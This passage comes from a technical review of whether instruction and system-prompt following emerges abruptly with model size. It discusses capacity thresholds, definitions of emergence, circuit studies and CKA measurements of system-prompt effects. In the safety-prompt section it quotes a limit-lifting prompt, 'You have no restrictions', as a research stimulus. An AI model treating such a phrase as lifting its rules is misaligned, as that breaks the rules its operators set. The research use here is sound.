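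With a fixed mixture, small models memorized almost none of the biographies. Above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%, and this threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the mixture. The test used greedy decoding and required an exact match, two of the cut-offs that can turn steady improvement into a jump. But the transition also appeared in the validation loss, which has no cut-off.

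More training didn't help the models below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model trained on a mixture with 20% biographies still had near-zero accuracy after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. A model lowers its overall loss most by using each unit of capacity where it helps most. Let $r$ be the share of biographies in the mixture and $p$ the frequency of each fact among them. A unit of capacity used to store facts lowers the overall loss by $rp$. If the loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $C + AM^{-\alpha}$, using the unit for web text instead lowers the overall loss by

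$$(1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-\alpha-1}$$

The benefit for web text is large in a small model and shrinks as capacity grows. Storing facts becomes worthwhile only when the two benefits are equal, at

$$M^{*} = \left(\frac{(1-r)\,A\,\alpha}{r\,p}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

Below $M^{*}$, the best strategy is to learn no facts at all, even if there would be room for every one of them.

This is a transition in what the model learns, and no change of score would remove it. Yet even here the theory predicts a ramp and not a true jump. Above $M^{*}$, all additional capacity goes to facts. If storing them all takes capacity $H$, the share learned is

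$$\frac{M - M^{*}}{H} \quad \text{for } M^{*} \le M \le M^{*} + H$$

The ramp looks like a step when $H$ is small compared with $M^{*}$.

The measurements show a ramp too, at least when the researchers changed the mixture instead of the size. These are the average results for three training runs of the 70-million-parameter model:

| Share of biographies in the mixture | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
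|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Runs with the same mixture had a standard deviation of about 3 points or less, so they didn't split into successes and failures as the addition models did.

The threshold is also predictable. In theory, a model with capacity $M$ learns a fact only if the fact's frequency in training is at least about $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Gu and colleagues tested this by making some invented people appear much more often than others. They predicted an exponent of 1.283 from the loss on web text and measured 1.152. Small models learn common facts, so their results help forecast when larger models will learn rare ones. This transition is real, but it would not fully qualify as emergence under the usual definition, which includes unpredictability.

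A similar competition could delay compliance in small models if conversations with system prompts made up only a tiny part of their training. However, the capacity explanation for the FLAN results was similar, and the Flan-T5 results are evidence against it. Gu and colleagues also expect thresholds to be harder to see when the training data are varied, because different facts have different thresholds. System prompts contain many kinds of instructions, so the thresholds for following them could be harder to see for the same reason.

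A transition can also show up in another measure but not in the loss. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Statistics about the words it produced changed suddenly during training, but the loss curves showed nothing unusual. The evidence is weak because it comes from one very small model and from statistics that the researchers chose in order to find such a change.

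### A stricter definition of emergence

Because Krakauer and colleagues define emergence by what happens inside a system, they hold that no accuracy curve, steep or smooth, can settle whether an ability is emergent. They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold:

- As the system grows, it takes on a new organization that has a simpler description.
- The system changes rapidly or discontinuously to such an organization.
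- The model compresses information and uses the compressed form.
- It develops new building blocks for encoding regularities.
- What it learns on one task helps it with different ones.

An abrupt change is only one of the criteria for emergence, and it isn't enough without the new organization. Krakauer and colleagues compare some jumps to the sudden improvement in a computer program when someone adds the last piece it needs to work, which they don't count as emergence.

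Krakauer and colleagues also hesitate to call a behaviour emergent if extensive training has effectively programmed it into the model. This applies to system prompts, since developers use post-training to teach models to obey them. On this view, even a true jump in compliance at some model size might only show that the training had begun to work. They don't rule out emergence in trained systems, but they ask for stronger evidence of it.

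Berti and colleagues turn the standard into three tests. Researchers would have to find a simple internal mechanism that tracks the ability, show that interfering with the mechanism changes the behaviour, and show that the mechanism explains the behaviour without reference to individual weights.

One candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, although its training data contained only sequences of legal moves. But a later study described the same representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues consider the case unsettled.

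### The same parts at different sizes

If larger models follow their input by a new mechanism, smaller models should lack it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a search for such a difference in four Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The task involved no system prompt. The models had to learn labels from examples in the prompt, which is close to the swapped-label test that small models failed in 2023.

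The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible for this ability, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They found the same parts of the mechanism at every model size, spread over more heads in larger models. They also intervened on the mechanism by adding an internal signal fitted to each model. This raised the log-probability of the right label relative to the alternatives by 1.75 in the smallest model and 1.11 in the largest. The ability seems to strengthen without a new mechanism, at least from 0.6 billion parameters upward.

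The 189 heads identified in the 4-billion-parameter pretrained model still kept 79% of the measured effect in its post-trained version, while a random set of the same size kept none.

*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) supports the same conclusion for simple instructions in an ordinary prompt. Researchers gave a model a short list, such as a fruit and a metal, and asked for one of the items. They then replaced the model's internal representation of the request at different layers. Past a certain layer, the replacement no longer changed the answer, which shows that the model had already begun to carry out the original request. The position of this layer was consistent across Llama models.

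Behaviour and mechanism don't always emerge at the same time, however. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) compares two small transformers that learned abstract patterns such as "first and third items match". The 12-layer model reached 95% accuracy with no sign of the mechanism the researchers were looking for, which appeared only after about 6.5 times as much training. In the 2-layer model, accuracy and mechanism appeared together. The larger model seems to have solved the task at first with simple statistics, which the smaller one lacked the capacity to do. With a larger vocabulary, the delay mostly disappeared.

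A model could start to obey an instruction without any new mechanism, and could later acquire one with no visible change in its compliance. A missing mechanism is also hard to interpret in a model that can't do the task at all. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) therefore checked separately whether each model gave the right type of answer, even if the answer was wrong, before searching for internal representations of an instruction.

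### What system prompts change inside a model

Only one of these internal studies used system prompts. Usama and Chang tested 17 post-trained models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 20 system prompts in five categories: minimal prompts, personas, safety rules, output formats and areas of expertise. They paired each prompt with 100 questions and compared the model's internal activations for each question with and without the system prompt.

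Their measure of similarity is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For each layer, let $X$ hold the activations without the system prompt and $Y$ those with it, with one row per token and each column shifted to have an average of zero. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the tokens are related to each other in the same way in both cases, even if the system prompt has rotated or uniformly stretched the activations. A value of 0 means that the two patterns have nothing in common.

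Usama and Chang counted a layer as altered if its average CKA was below 0.95. For comparison, the average was 0.997 when they compared activations under identical prompts. These are the results for Qwen2.5, with the last row calculated from the two above it:

| Qwen2.5 parameters (billions) | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 28 | 36 | 28 | 48 | 64 | 80 |
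| Share of layers altered | 3.6% | 13.9% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 19.4% | 20.1% |
| Approximate number altered | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 16 |

The share of altered layers rises steeply with model size at first and then levels off. But part of the early rise comes from differences in the models' total number of layers. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models both have five altered layers, and the share is higher in the larger one only because it has fewer layers in total. The rest of the early rise, from one altered layer to five, is based on a comparison of two models.

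Other families don't share the pattern. In Google's Gemma 2, the share was 46.2% at 2 billion parameters and 45.2% at 9 billion. In three models from the Llama family, it rose from 35.7% at 3 billion to 59.4% at 8 billion and 64.2% at 70 billion. An OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters had the highest share, 68.8%, which was more than three times that of the largest Qwen2.5 model. If a reorganization happens at a certain size, that size isn't the same in every family, and Gemma 2 shows no sign of one within the range tested.

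To test whether the unaltered layers carried any information about the system prompt, Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier for each layer to identify the prompt's category from the change in activations. In the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the classifiers were right 97.8% of the time on average and at least 85% of the time at every layer, compared with 21% for guessing. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model therefore carried this information in all its layers, including the 27 that counted as unaltered.

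The classifier could have succeeded by recognizing the 19 individual prompts in the test instead of their categories. The model also may not use the information that the classifier can read. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that smaller models register a system prompt more than their replies suggest.

To test whether the altered layers affect behaviour, the researchers replaced activations in the five most altered layers with those from a run without the system prompt, then measured how much of the reply to a programming request was code. In 16 of the 17 models, this share changed more than when they replaced activations in the five least altered layers. This partly meets the second of Berti and colleagues' tests, but the researchers did not identify a simple mechanism inside those layers.

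### Altered layers are not compliance

A model can follow an instruction even when few of its layers are altered. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had one altered layer out of 28, yet a model of the same size usually stayed in French when told to. Usama and Chang's prompts did not include the French instruction, so the two figures don't conflict, but they show that the average share of altered layers is a poor guide to any one instruction.

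Safety prompts altered an average of 7.3% of layers in the 14 smaller models, compared with 50.3% for personas. Usama and Chang conclude that models read safety rules without deeply acting on them. But a model may need only a small internal change to refuse a request, whereas speaking like a Shakespearean actor affects every sentence. The prompt "You have no restrictions" also altered the layers in almost the same pattern as prompts that imposed restrictions, with an average correlation of 0.997, so this measure can't show whether the model obeyed.

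Models with a larger share of altered layers tended to show larger differences between their replies to different system prompts (a rank correlation of 0.76). But two replies can differ greatly even if neither follows its system prompt.

The share of altered layers is also a thresholded score, like a pass rate. With the cut-off at 0.95, the share would jump from zero to 100% if the average CKA of every layer fell from 0.96 to 0.94 between two model sizes. The choice of cut-off matters most for the models that seem least affected. With a cut-off of 0.90, the smallest Qwen2.5 model has no altered layers, while with 0.99 every model has at least 10%. The ranking of the models stays nearly the same, but a ranking can't show whether the share rises abruptly with size.

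CKA adds a bend of its own. Usama and Chang show mathematically that for small changes, the distance from 1 grows with the square of the change in activations. Suppose that the change caused by a system prompt grows by equal steps over four model sizes:

| Size of the change (invented units) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Altered at a cut-off of 0.95 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

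The influence of the system prompt rises steadily, but the cut-off classifies each layer as either unaltered or altered, which makes the change look sudden. To look for a real transition, researchers would have to plot the average change in each layer against model size, without applying the cut-off.

Other internal measures have similar weaknesses. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered models by editing their activations instead of prompting them. For example, they added a pattern associated with Paris and measured how much more likely words about Paris became. With the usual method, the effect grew steadily across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and looked like an ability that emerges with size.

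The trend depended on three choices in the method. The researchers did not scale the edit to each model's activations, so it ranged from 12% to 27% of their typical size. They applied it at a fixed layer and strength, and they measured only the probability of the target word, without comparing it with that of another word. Correcting any one of these choices removed the clear trend. With all three corrected, the effect was present at every model size and rose by 0.31 per doubling of parameters (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73). This result is compatible with no growth, but also with a moderate rise that five models were too few to detect.
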